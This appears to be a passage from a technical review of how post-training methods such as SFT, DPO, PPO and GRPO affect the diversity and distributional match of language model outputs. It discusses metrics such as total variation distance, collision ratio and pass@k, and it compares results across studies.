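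The order of training is a harder problem. Nobody trained the base model directly on Instruct's SFT data, so the study compares narrow data with narrow data followed by broad data. The results also come from one model family at one size, without repeated training runs. The researchers analysed models that others had trained and left varying the data to future work.

The RL-Zero models come closer to a controlled test, since they share a method and a base model but differ in their prompts and rewards. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the base model scored 0.32 and the model trained with mathematics rewards scored 0.31, while the models trained with code, instruction-following and general rewards scored between 0.16 and 0.18. However, a later code model with more training steps scored 0.31, which weakens the evidence that the reward matters.

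### Studies that blame one stage

O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) had also tried earlier to find the stage responsible, in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. They trained a series of models under controlled conditions and measured diversity after each step. They measured variety in next-token predictions separately from variety in finished outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. Later papers have cited this work for different conclusions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites it as attributing the loss of diversity in creative tasks to the reward step, while a paper on SFT by Li and others cites it as evidence that SFT reduces diversity.

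The same Olmo 3 study reports that Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) found the steepest drop at DPO when models wrote stories. In its own story results, however, SFT removed 56 points of the base model's diversity in Think and 49 in Instruct, while DPO removed only 6 and 9. For reasoning tasks, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, also attribute the loss to SFT. They found that as SFT made a model's first answer more accurate, the chance of at least one correct answer among several samples soon fell, and reinforcement learning did not restore it. Each finding may be right for the models tested, and they conflict only if we read them as general claims about DPO or SFT.

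Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue more generally against the usual SFT loss in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the training example contains the third. The gradient pushes the third token's score up by 0.8 and the others' down by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Training on "I like coffee" therefore makes "tea" less likely, even though "tea" would also be sensible. The gradient keeps pushing in this direction until the training token has all the probability.

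That conclusion holds for a single example that the model sees over and over. When the examples vary, the average push on token $i$ is

$$p_i - \pi_i$$

where $p_i$ is the token's frequency in the data and $\pi_i$ is its probability under the model. If 60% of the examples say "coffee" and 40% say "tea", the pushes cancel once the model gives the two words 60% and 40% of the time. SFT's target is the spread of its data. It narrows a model if the examples come from a narrow source, or if each prompt has only one example and training continues until the model has memorised it. This fits what happened to Olmo 3, where two teachers narrowed the model and a wider set of sources made it more varied again.

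The choice of loss still matters. Li and colleagues designed GEM, an alternative loss that stops raising a training token's probability once that token is the most likely. They report that GEM produced more varied outputs than the usual loss, and it often matched the usual loss's performance with half as many samples.

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, ran the opposite experiment, keeping the SFT method fixed and changing who wrote the answers. They took about 15,000 questions and trained Llama 3.1 models on answers from people, from one language model, or from four. They then measured the perplexity of the trained models' outputs under the original Llama model, where lower means more predictable. For the 8-billion-parameter version, perplexity was 1.30 before the extra training, 1.26 after training on one model's answers, 1.38 after four models' and 2.68 after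 people's.

This experiment provides the most direct evidence that the source of SFT data matters, but perplexity is an imperfect measure of diversity. A model that always gave the same strange answer would have high perplexity. The single teacher was also the same Llama model that was later trained, so its answers were bound to have low perplexity under the original model. Because that model had already been instruction-trained, the experiment provides little evidence about how a base model first loses diversity.

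### Was the narrowness there already?

In August 2026, Fortier, Chen and West argued in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that researchers should look for the cause earlier, in pretraining. They argued that a model learns to favour certain answers at that stage, and that later training reveals and strengthens this tendency.

They first measured similarity after each stage, with fifty answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts. Subtracting their average cosine similarities from 1 gives these diversity scores:

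| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

Fortier and colleagues stress that answers were already similar after SFT and call the later changes modest. That is fair for Olmo 3, but DPO removed about a third of the remaining diversity from both Tülu models. The prompts came from a set known to draw similar answers, and the comparison has no base model, so it can't show how much of the similarity SFT caused.

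To test SFT directly, they next used it to train the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the topics they would test. Then they asked the model for 100 metaphors on each of five topics, including time, doubt and hope. On average, the most common image for a topic accounted for 39% of the answers. The examples had taught the model a format, but its tendency to compare time to a river must have come from something other than those examples.

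They then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the model's most common image, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers. When it used an unlikely one, such as "Time is a sandwich", the model never repeated it. Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it. This conclusion is too strong, because five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough for the model to learn it. Real SFT datasets contain thousands of examples in one teacher's style, so they are more like the test with repeated copies than the test with a single one.

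Base models also converged without any further training. When a prompt began "Here is a metaphor about time", Llama's base model produced many different images. When the researchers added "Sure! Happy to help." before it, as an assistant might, the model used a river 87% of the time. The base models of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 most often used a thief, at 85% and 76%. Convergence was weaker on other topics, and the most common image for nostalgia appeared in only 16% to 31% of answers.

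A base model's diversity therefore depends heavily on how it is prompted, which makes it an unstable baseline. Some of the 62% of diversity that Think lost at SFT may reflect a switch to the assistant's manner, which a few words in the prompt can also produce. But later training can change which answer is most common. Olmo 3's base model most often described time as a thief, yet time is a river in every sample answer that Fortier and colleagues print from its SFT, DPO and final checkpoints. Pretraining also can't explain why two methods that start from the same SFT checkpoint differ in diversity, as PPO and KTO did on Reddit data.

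### Which claims survive

DPO usually reduces diversity. It lowered semantic diversity on 12 of 15 tasks in Think, on 14 of 15 in Instruct, and in all four models that Fortier and colleagues tested. But DPO alone doesn't determine the size of the loss, which ranged from 4% to 71% of the remaining diversity even among the tasks in the earlier table.

SFT usually reduces diversity when it is applied to a base model with the datasets that developers now use, but the method doesn't always have this effect, since Instruct's SFT stage increased diversity. General claims about reinforcement learning are even less reliable. PPO left Kirk and colleagues' largest model giving nearly the same summary each time for a given post, while the GRPO stage changed diversity in Olmo 3's two main lineages by 4 or 5 points in opposite directions. The Olmo 3 stages include neither KTO nor ORPO, so the evidence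 for those methods is still the conflicting results of the side-by-side tests.

Separating DPO's data from its starting checkpoint would take only two more training runs in the Olmo 3 family:

| Starting checkpoint | Think's preference pairs | Instruct's preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Think after SFT | −4 | not tested |
| Instruct after SFT | −23 if the checkpoint is the cause | −23 |

The lower-left entry is a prediction. If the measured loss there were close to 4 points, the preference pairs would be the more likely cause. To test the method as well, researchers would repeat all four combinations with KTO, and with PPO using a reward model trained on the same pairs. They would tune β for each method and run each combination with several random seeds. They would also need an SFT checkpoint trained on Instruct's data directly from the base model, to remove the influence of Think's two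 teachers. If a gap between DPO and PPO appeared with every starting checkpoint and both sets of pairs, that would be good evidence that the methods themselves cause it.

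## Do the outputs match the distribution they should have?

Comparisons of training methods usually measure a model's diversity against that of an earlier checkpoint, which may itself be too narrow or too varied. Some tasks have a target distribution that doesn't depend on a model, such as the even split between heads and tails for a fair coin, or the split of people's answers to a survey question. Distributional match is how closely the frequencies of a model's answers fit such a target. A model can give widely varied answers and still miss the target, so distributional match and diversity need to be measured separately.

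### Measuring the distance from a target

Total variation distance compares the target probability $p(a)$ of each answer with the model's probability $q(a)$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|$$

The total variation distance between the model's distribution and the target is the share of the model's answers that would have to change to make the frequencies agree. It is 0 when all the frequencies agree and 1 when the model never gives any of the target's answers.

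Suppose a user asks a model for fair coin flips, and its outputs vary too little, with heads 97 times in 100. Its probability is 0.47 too high for heads and 0.47 too low for tails, so the distance is $(0.47 + 0.47)/2 = 0.47$.

Now suppose people split 70 to 30 between two answers, but a model spreads its replies evenly over ten. Its probability is 0.6 too low for the majority answer, 0.2 too low for the minority answer and 0.1 too high for each of the other eight. The distance is $(0.6 + 0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.8$. This model is further from its target than the coin-flipper because it is too diverse, yet it would score excellently on most diversity metrics.

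Total variation distance ignores the order of the answers. If 10% of a model's replies move from "very happy" to "rather happy", the distance is 0.1, and it is still 0.1 if they move to "not at all happy" instead. Wasserstein distance multiplies the probability moved by how far it moves. With four options one step apart, the Wasserstein distance is 0.1 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) can use it on OpinionQA, a set of American survey questions, because every option has a position on a scale. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports Wasserstein distance alongside Jensen–Shannon distance, which treats the options as unordered categories.

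Researchers often have to estimate the model's probabilities by sampling, as *Sample What You Say* (2026) does for models trained to sample from a given distribution. Small samples exaggerate the distance between the model's distribution and the target. In sixteen tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads differs from 0.5 by about 0.10 on average, so sixteen answers per prompt, a common number in diversity studies, are too few to reveal a small mismatch.

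### Too repetitive or too varied

Skobelev and colleagues compare a model's spread with a target's by using the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. Their collision ratio is

$$R = \frac{\sum_a q(a)^2}{\sum_a p(a)^2}$$

A ratio above 1 means mode collapse, in which the model repeats itself more than the target does, and a ratio below 1 means over-dispersion. Whole programs almost never match exactly, so for code the ratio uses the average similarity between two programs instead of the chance of a match.

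| Target (%) | Model (%) | Total variation distance | Collision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 97 / 3 | 0.47 | 1.88 |
| 70 / 30 | 10 for each of ten answers | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 70 / 30 | 30 / 70 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the model has exactly the right spread but has swapped the majority and the minority. A model that matches its target distribution, however, must also have the right spread. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the difference in collision probability shrinks to zero as a model approaches its target distribution.

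Researchers tested four small instruction-trained models, two from the Gemma family and two from Qwen3.5, on three large surveys of social and political attitudes. Each prompt described a person by characteristics such as age, sex and education, and asked for one of the listed answers. The researchers compared each model's probabilities for those answers with the answers of at least 60 real respondents from the same group. They did this for about 34,500 combinations of question and group.

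Three of the four models were too repetitive on every survey, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, had medians between 0.99 and 1.10, so no model was clearly too varied. Qwen3.5-2B still did not answer as people do, since the median total variation distance was at least 0.32 for every model on every survey.

Over-dispersion did appear in code. On about 2,600 programming problems, the Qwen models had median ratios of 0.74 and 0.84 against human solutions, while the Gemma models had 1.04 and 1.64. But the human programs had all passed a judge, whereas the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Just 43% of the smaller Qwen model's outputs and 14% of the larger one's were valid. Some of the apparent excess variety may therefore come from wrong programs. The models also ran with different default settings, so the experiment shows that over-dispersion can occur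 but gives little idea of how common it is.

A short calculation shows how a model can miss in either direction. Write $b(a) = q(a) - p(a)$ for the model's error on each answer. The difference in collision probability is then

$$\sum_a q(a)^2 - \sum_a p(a)^2 = \sum_a b(a)^2 + 2\sum_a p(a)\, b(a)$$

The first term on the right can only increase the model's repetition. The second is negative when the model takes probability away from the target's common answers. For the model that spreads its replies over ten answers, the terms are 0.48 and −0.96, so its repetition is 0.48 below the target's. When researchers average over repeated training runs, random variation between runs adds another term that can only increase repetition.

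Further SFT on human answers brought the models close to the target. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model's median collision ratio on every survey was within 10% of 1. At the largest sample sizes, the median total variation distance fell to between 0.06 and 0.11. Training on small amounts of data could worsen the match, and Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on one survey rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before it recovered. The ratios also stayed close to 1 when Skobelev and colleagues compared the models with respondents whose answers were not used in training. However, the models had trained on the same questions, so these results do not show that a model would match people on new ones.

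### Random numbers, games and poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) tests models on tasks in which being unpredictable is an advantage. It compares the Llama 3.1 base model, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four models built on it: the Tülu 3 checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and after the final reinforcement learning stage, and Meta's Llama-Instruct.

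West and Potts first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid replies from each. The base models came closest to choosing all eleven numbers equally often. The trained models favoured 7, a number people also tend to choose, and most deviated from an even spread by roughly ten or more times as much as the base model. Raising the temperature did not solve the problem. Even when each trained 8-billion-parameter model's token probabilities were at least as spread out as the base model's, its numbers were less even than the base model's, because much of the extra probability went to invalid replies.

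Asking for ten numbers at a time gave a different result. At 70 billion parameters, all three Tülu models used the eleven numbers more evenly than the base model did, but they did so by avoiding repeats. A random sequence of this kind most often contains three repeats, and only about one in 650 contains none, yet every trained model most often produced sequences with none. The fit improved for individual numbers but worsened for whole sequences, so a claim about fit has to specify which of the two it concerns.

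Two games then tested whether predictability is costly. In rock–paper–scissors, the opponent could see the model's probabilities and played the best reply to its likeliest move. In hide-and-seek, the opponent searched the likeliest hiding place. The net score is the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost:

| Model | Rock–paper–scissors, 8B | Rock–paper–scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
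|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu after SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, final | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

Base models did best in every column, though none played randomly. Most of the decline came from SFT in hide-and-seek and from DPO in rock–paper–scissors. The final stage changed the scores by about 5 points or less. These are successive stages of one recipe, with different data at each stage, so the results can't be used to rank SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as methods. But adding Tülu's DPO stage did make the model easier to predict in both games at both sizes.

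West and Potts ran twelve contests in which people compared four-line poems from the 70-billion-parameter base, final Tülu and Llama-Instruct models. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, but the best-liked poem on only one and the most pleasant on none. Across the poems, preference had a modest correlation with pleasantness (0.34) and almost none with originality (−0.08). The sample was small, with five poems per model on each topic, but the pattern fits the idea that preference data favours typical text. Because poems have no target distribution, this experiment concerns originality more than fit.

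### Variation between simulated people

Researchers who use language models in place of survey respondents need the simulated people to differ from one another as real people do. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) tested whether they do, using 7-billion-parameter models. It simulated different people by raising the temperature or by describing someone's race, gender, home town, age and job in the prompt.

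In one task, 150 simulated people named the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, and each person answered twice. The metric compares the difference $\Delta E$ between a person's own two colours with the average difference between people:

$$d_w = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \frac{|\Delta E_{\mathrm{internal}}(s) - \Delta E_{\mathrm{population}}(s)|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

A high score should mean that individuals have stable associations of their own. Real people scored 15.82, higher than any model. Models trained on preferences scored an estimated 0.495 lower than the models they were paired with, which is about 3% of the human score if the estimate is in the metric's own units.

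The other task asked questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A statistical model then estimated the probability that the population held more than one version of a concept. For real people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. It was much lower for most language models, and preference training lowered it by a further 0.079. Unlike people, the language models did not disagree more about politicians than about animals.

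Two simulated people gave the same answer no more often than two real people did, but the simulated people's disagreements rarely formed consistent points of view. Putting unrelated or scrambled sentences before the question added more diversity than describing a person did. Noise can therefore bring the amount of variation closer to the human level without making the answers resemble those of a human population.

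Murthy and colleagues compared preference-trained models with other models, not one training method with another. Their five pairs include models trained with PPO, DPO and a third method, but these models also differ in training data and often in developer. The only PPO model was paired with the Llama 2 base model, which gave too many invalid answers to be usable in either task.

### Several views in one answer

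*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) offers a more favourable explanation for why trained models' answers are similar. A base model asked a contested question may argue yes in one sample and no in the next, while a trained model may give both sides every time. The trained model's samples then resemble one another, but each contains more of the debate. In terms the paper takes from earlier work, the base model shows distributional pluralism, which means that views vary between answers. The trained model shows Overton pluralism, which means that one answer covers several views and is named after the range of opinions acceptable in public.

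They tested this on Llama 2 7B and its Chat version, with five answers to each question. The similarity score below is the share of word stems that two answers have in common, and GPT-4 rated helpfulness from 1 to 5. These are the results for a set of short questions on controversial topics:

| Model | Helpfulness | Similarity | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 2.21 | 0.17 | 37 |
| Llama 2 base with example answers in the prompt | 4.00 | 0.23 | 203 |
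| Llama 2 Chat | 4.78 | 0.36 | 412 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.37 | 0.45 | 98 |

Most of the base model's answers took one side, while the Chat model's answers much more often presented both. On a second set of open-ended questions, Lake and colleagues looked for content in the base model's answers that the Chat model had left out. The answers with a lot of this content tended to be unhelpful, so Lake and colleagues conclude that training removed little of value.

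This is good evidence that a fall in diversity between samples can overstate the loss of information. But longer answers do not seem to be the whole explanation, because in the table GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were less than a quarter as long as the Chat model's and even more alike. The base model with examples in its prompt was fairly helpful, and its answers were much less alike than either model's, so a model can become much more helpful without its answers becoming as similar as the Chat model's. Also, GPT-4 judged which missing content was useful, and it may have undervalued unusual answers.

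The explanation also doesn't apply when a task calls for a single choice. A model can't play rock and paper at once, and a simulated voter has to pick a candidate. If people split 70 to 30 between yes and no and a model always answers "both", the total variation distance between the model's answers and theirs is 1. "Both" may be the most useful answer for a reader, but the reader can't tell from it that one view is more than twice as common as the other.

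A compromise answer can also leave out the views it is supposed to combine. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared published debate essays with essays from five recent models. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping essential hygiene but no longer pursuing total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers took that position. Others wrote about religious ritual or how standards of cleanliness differ between cultures.

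Prompts that demanded variety produced more varied arguments, but these still didn't closely match the ones people made. Across 195 debates, 82% of one model's main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 65% of the human writers' arguments. Yet that model covered only 55% of the distinct arguments people had made. Each debate had only about five human essays, so some of the model's arguments that don't appear in them may well be ones that people hold. Kim and colleagues tested finished models, so their results don't show which stage of training was responsible for the mismatch.

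### What this says about PPO, DPO and the rest

Most of the evidence on individual methods is about DPO. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) applied it to two instruction-trained models, using two collections of human-written answers. After SFT on those answers, DPO moved the models' outputs away from human answers in all four combinations of model and data. Without this SFT step, DPO moved the outputs closer in three of the four. The preferred and rejected answers were both human-written and came from the same pool as the SFT data, so a switch to machine-written text can't explain the result.

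The formula for the optimum helps explain why the starting point matters. Suppose 70% of people give one answer and 30% another, and the model matches that split exactly after SFT. If people also prefer the majority answer 70% of the time, training with β = 1 multiplies the model's 7-to-3 odds by 7/3. The optimal model then gives the majority answer 84% of the time, so its total variation distance from the human distribution rises from 0 to 0.14. At β = 0.1, it gives the majority answer more than 99.9% of the time. A model that starts far from the human distribution can move closer to it if the reward favours answers the model gives too rarely.

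More data would not correct this mismatch. Skobelev and colleagues distinguish between error from limited data or imperfect training and error built into the objective, though they tested no preference method. A larger sample of human answers can bring SFT closer to a human target, but even perfect training with PPO or DPO would leave the tilt that the reward adds. None of these studies measures how large the mismatch is for PPO.

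GRPO can optimize fit directly if its reward depends on a target distribution, as in *Sample What You Say*, but that is weak evidence about GRPO with an ordinary reward for each answer. None of these studies measures fit for KTO or ORPO. The side-by-side comparisons included PPO, KTO and ORPO but measured only how much a model's answers differed from one another. KTO greatly reduced diversity in one of them, which could have moved the model closer to the range of answers people would give or further from it.

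## When does counting diversity change which method looks best?

Counting diversity can change which method looks best only if the method with the highest win rate doesn't also have the most diverse outputs. In Kirk and colleagues' LLaMA-7B summaries, for example, best-of-16 beat PPO on both win rate and across-input diversity, so counting diversity gave no reason to prefer PPO. More often, different methods lead on the two measures, and the choice depends on how much diversity matters.

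### Dominated methods

One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every reported measure and better on at least one. With win rate $W$ and diversity $D$, method A dominates method B if

$$W_A \geq W_B, \qquad D_A \geq D_B, \qquad \text{and at least one of these is strict.}$$

Someone who values both measures, however unequally, has no reason to choose B. The methods that no other method dominates form the undominated set, or Pareto front.

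The summarisation results of Karouzos and colleagues show how this works. The table gives each method's win rate on news articles, in percent, and its Sentence-BERT diversity, for two of their four sets of training data:

| Method | Win rate, teacher's news data | Diversity, teacher's news data | Win rate, Reddit data | Diversity, Reddit data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 83.4 | 0.07 | 36.1 | 0.46 |
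| PPO | 61 | 0.22 | 59.7 | 0.21 |
| GRPO | 80.2 | 0.25 | 58.8 | 0.35 |
| DPO | 78.5 | 0.07 | 58.1 | 0.24 |
| KTO | 83.0 | 0.07 | 51.1 | 0.41 |
| ORPO | 82.4 | 0.08 | 35.3 | 0.32 |

With the teacher's data, KTO has the highest win rate of the five preference methods, 2.8 points above GRPO's. But GRPO's summaries are more than three times as varied, so neither method dominates the other. GRPO dominates DPO and PPO. No method dominates ORPO, because its diversity is 0.01 higher than KTO's.

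Adding SFT to the comparison removes KTO from the set, because SFT has a slightly higher win rate than KTO and the same diversity to two decimal places. On these figures, KTO's preference training improved neither measure.

With Reddit data, SFT beats ORPO on both win rate (36.07% against 35.30%) and diversity (0.46 against 0.32), and GRPO beats DPO on both. Among the remaining methods (PPO, GRPO, KTO and SFT), the one with the higher win rate always has the lower diversity.

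### How firm are these verdicts?

SFT's win rate is only 0.77 points higher than ORPO's, and the table of win rates has no error bars. If the judge's verdicts on different articles were independent, each model would need about 31,000 articles for a gap of that size to equal two standard errors. The 2.8-point gap between KTO and GRPO would require about 1,500 per model.

Karouzos and colleagues also retrained SFT and the three offline methods on a tenth of the teacher's data, which gives a rough idea of how much the scores move between training runs. Win rates on news changed by 0.2 to 1.4 points. KTO rose to 84.4% and SFT to 83.7%, which reversed their order. SFT's dominance over KTO is therefore unreliable, and so is its win-rate advantage over ORPO. ORPO's lower diversity with Reddit data is a much larger difference.

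The finding that SFT dominates ORPO also applies only to news articles. On Reddit posts, the kind of text used to train both, ORPO's win rate was slightly higher than SFT's (60.96% against 59.57%). Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity only on news, so their results don't show whether SFT dominates ORPO on Reddit posts.

For every row of the table, Karouzos and colleagues sampled the answers for the judge at a temperature of 0.7 but measured diversity at 1.0, so no single setting of the GRPO model is known to give both an 80.2% win rate and a diversity of 0.25. At 0.7 its summaries would probably be less varied, and at 1.0 they might win less often.

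Adding measures makes it less likely that one method dominates another. With Reddit data, DPO's summaries had more varied wording than GRPO's, so GRPO no longer dominates DPO if expectation-adjusted distinct is added as a third measure. With enough measures, almost every method will lead on something, and keeping only the undominated methods will no longer narrow the choice.

### Weighted scores

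To get a single winner from an undominated set, researchers can combine the measures into a weighted score:

$$S = (1 - w)\,W + w\,D$$

Here $w$ is the weight on diversity. With win rate written as a fraction, so that both measures run from about 0 to 1, the scores for KTO and GRPO with the teacher's data are as follows:

| Weight on diversity | KTO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.830 | 0.802 |
| 0.1 | 0.754 | 0.747 |
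| 0.2 | 0.678 | 0.692 |
| 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.526 |

With win rate expressed as a fraction, GRPO overtakes KTO when diversity has a weight of about 0.14. This threshold depends on the units. If win rate is in percentage points (83.01 for KTO and 80.19 for GRPO), the threshold rises to 0.94.

A common remedy is to rescale each measure so that the worst method in the comparison scores 0 and the best scores 1. The winner can then depend on which other methods are included. Among the five preference methods, PPO has the lowest win rate, 61%, so GRPO's 80.2% becomes 0.87, and GRPO overtakes KTO at a weight on diversity of about 0.11. Without PPO, the lowest win rate is DPO's 78.5%, so GRPO's becomes 0.37, and GRPO overtakes KTO only at a weight of about 0.38. At a weight of 0.25, GRPO therefore wins with PPO included and KTO wins without it, even though PPO could never have come first because GRPO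 dominates it.

Some methods never get the best weighted score, whatever weight diversity is given, even though no other method dominates them. ORPO is an example in the comparison of preference methods. Its win rate is 0.63 points lower than KTO's, and its diversity is only 0.01 higher. GRPO's win rate is another 2.19 points lower, but its diversity is 0.17 higher than ORPO's, a loss of only about 0.13 points per 0.01 of diversity gained. Any weight on diversity large enough to rank ORPO above KTO would therefore also rank GRPO above ORPO.

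### Several attempts at the same problem

Any weight given to diversity assumes how much variety is worth. For tasks with checkable answers, researchers can measure part of that value directly by giving a model several attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ at each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is $1 - (1-p)^k$, and the benchmark score is the average over the problems.

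Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 40% of the time:

| Attempts | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 64% |
| 4 | 50% | 87% |
| 8 | 50% | 98% |

The first model is better for someone who will read only one answer, but the second is better for someone who has two or more attempts and a reliable way to recognise a correct answer.

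In practice, $p$ is unknown. Researchers draw $n$ answers to each problem, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the number $c$ that are correct. Putting $c/n$ in place of $p$ gives an estimate that is too low on average. The standard unbiased estimator, which Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced for programming tasks, instead asks how many groups of $k$ answers contain no correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

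The denominator counts all the ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ answers, and the numerator counts the choices in which every answer is wrong. The estimator is unbiased because a random group of $k$ answers from the $n$ is a fair sample of $k$ attempts. With 4 correct answers out of 16, for example, 495 of the 1,820 groups of four are all wrong, so the estimate of pass@4 is 73%, compared with 68% from the cruder formula.

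pass@k is not a diversity metric. It depends only on how a model's chances of success are spread over the problems. A model that words the same wrong solution in sixteen ways may score well on lexical diversity, but it gains nothing from its extra attempts.

### Base models against models trained with reinforcement learning

The best-known real crossover is between base models and the same models after reinforcement learning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the two on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly trained with GRPO and a reward for a correct final answer.

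The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up at tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate run, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256).

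A model given hundreds of attempts may reach a right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. The same crossover appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

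Loss of randomness explains only part of the gap. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its token probabilities were as spread out as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. They also found that adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.001, left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower than training without a penalty. This is further evidence that the penalty doesn't reliably protect diversity.

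Yue and colleagues' most useful experiment for comparing training methods used six reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, to train models on the same 2,000 problems without a KL penalty. They subtracted each trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256, and on 821 test problems the difference ranged only from 42.6 to 43.9 points. The trained models' pass@256 scores also differed little. Allowing many attempts therefore changed the ranking of base and trained models but gave little reason to prefer PPO or GRPO. The experiment did not include DPO, KTO or ORPO.

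The pass@k curves of two models do not always cross. Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Its pass@k was well above its base model's at every number of attempts, from one to hundreds.

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found a similar pattern during training. They compared how many training questions a model solved at least once during GRPO with how many the starting model solved when sampled equally often. GRPO solved more at first, but the starting model eventually overtook it.

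Song and colleagues found that during GRPO training, a model comes to give fewer different answers even to questions it has not solved. This is surprising because GRPO gets no reward signal from a question when every answer in the group is wrong. If training on one question had no effect on the others, the model would keep trying as wide a range of answers to its unsolved questions as it did at the start. The researchers' explanation is that as the model concentrates on particular answers to the questions it has solved, its answers to the others become less varied too.

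Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning ability of models trained with current methods remains bounded by that of the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can exceed that bound if it follows a curriculum. The crossover is a narrower claim than a permanent limit, and it is better supported. No finite number of failed attempts proves that a model cannot solve a problem, and the models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters.

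### A crossover between two trained models

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that the ranking of Olmo 3's two main lineages on the HumanEval programming tasks depends on the number of attempts allowed. With one attempt, the final Think model solved 87.7% of the tasks and the final Instruct model solved 81.2%. With sixteen attempts, Instruct led 98.2% to 95.7%.

HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the lead at sixteen attempts is four problems. The study also found that between 7% and 30% of the material in several benchmarks, including HumanEval, overlapped with the training data. The crossover appears in these results, but another sample of sixteen answers might not reproduce it.

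The study attributes this reversal to Think's extra samples mostly repeating the same solutions. That may be true of the few problems Think never solved, but in general Instruct's answers are not much more varied than Think's. The two lineages also used the same sequence of methods, so the reversal is not evidence for or against DPO or reinforcement learning.

### Majority voting

pass@k assumes that something can pick out the correct answer, such as a set of tests for a program. Where no such check exists, a system can sample several answers and return the most common one. Majority voting rewards a different kind of variety.

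The earlier model that solves every problem 40% of the time has the same pass@k however its wrong answers are distributed, but its accuracy under voting depends on that distribution. If the wrong answers are scattered over many different numbers, the correct number is the most common, and a vote over enough samples gets every problem right. If they are always the same number, that number gets 60% of the votes and the model gets every problem wrong.

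In the Olmo 3 study, voting over sixteen samples on GSM8K raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points, the RL-Zero models' by 22 to 26 points, and Think's by only 0.4 points. The study attributes Think's small gain to the similarity of its correct answers. A simpler reason is that Think already solved about 93% of the problems with one attempt, so it could gain at most 7 points. Voting on math problems also counts only final answers, so it does not measure whether correct solutions use different methods. The ranking did not change, since the base model rose from 56% to about 80%, still well behind Think.

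On algebra problems, the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and a Think model with its reasoning step switched off both solved about 49% with a single attempt, which left room for improvement. Voting over sixteen samples added 15 points to the RL-Zero model's accuracy and 7 to the Think model's, putting the RL-Zero model about 8 points ahead. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were also twice as varied.

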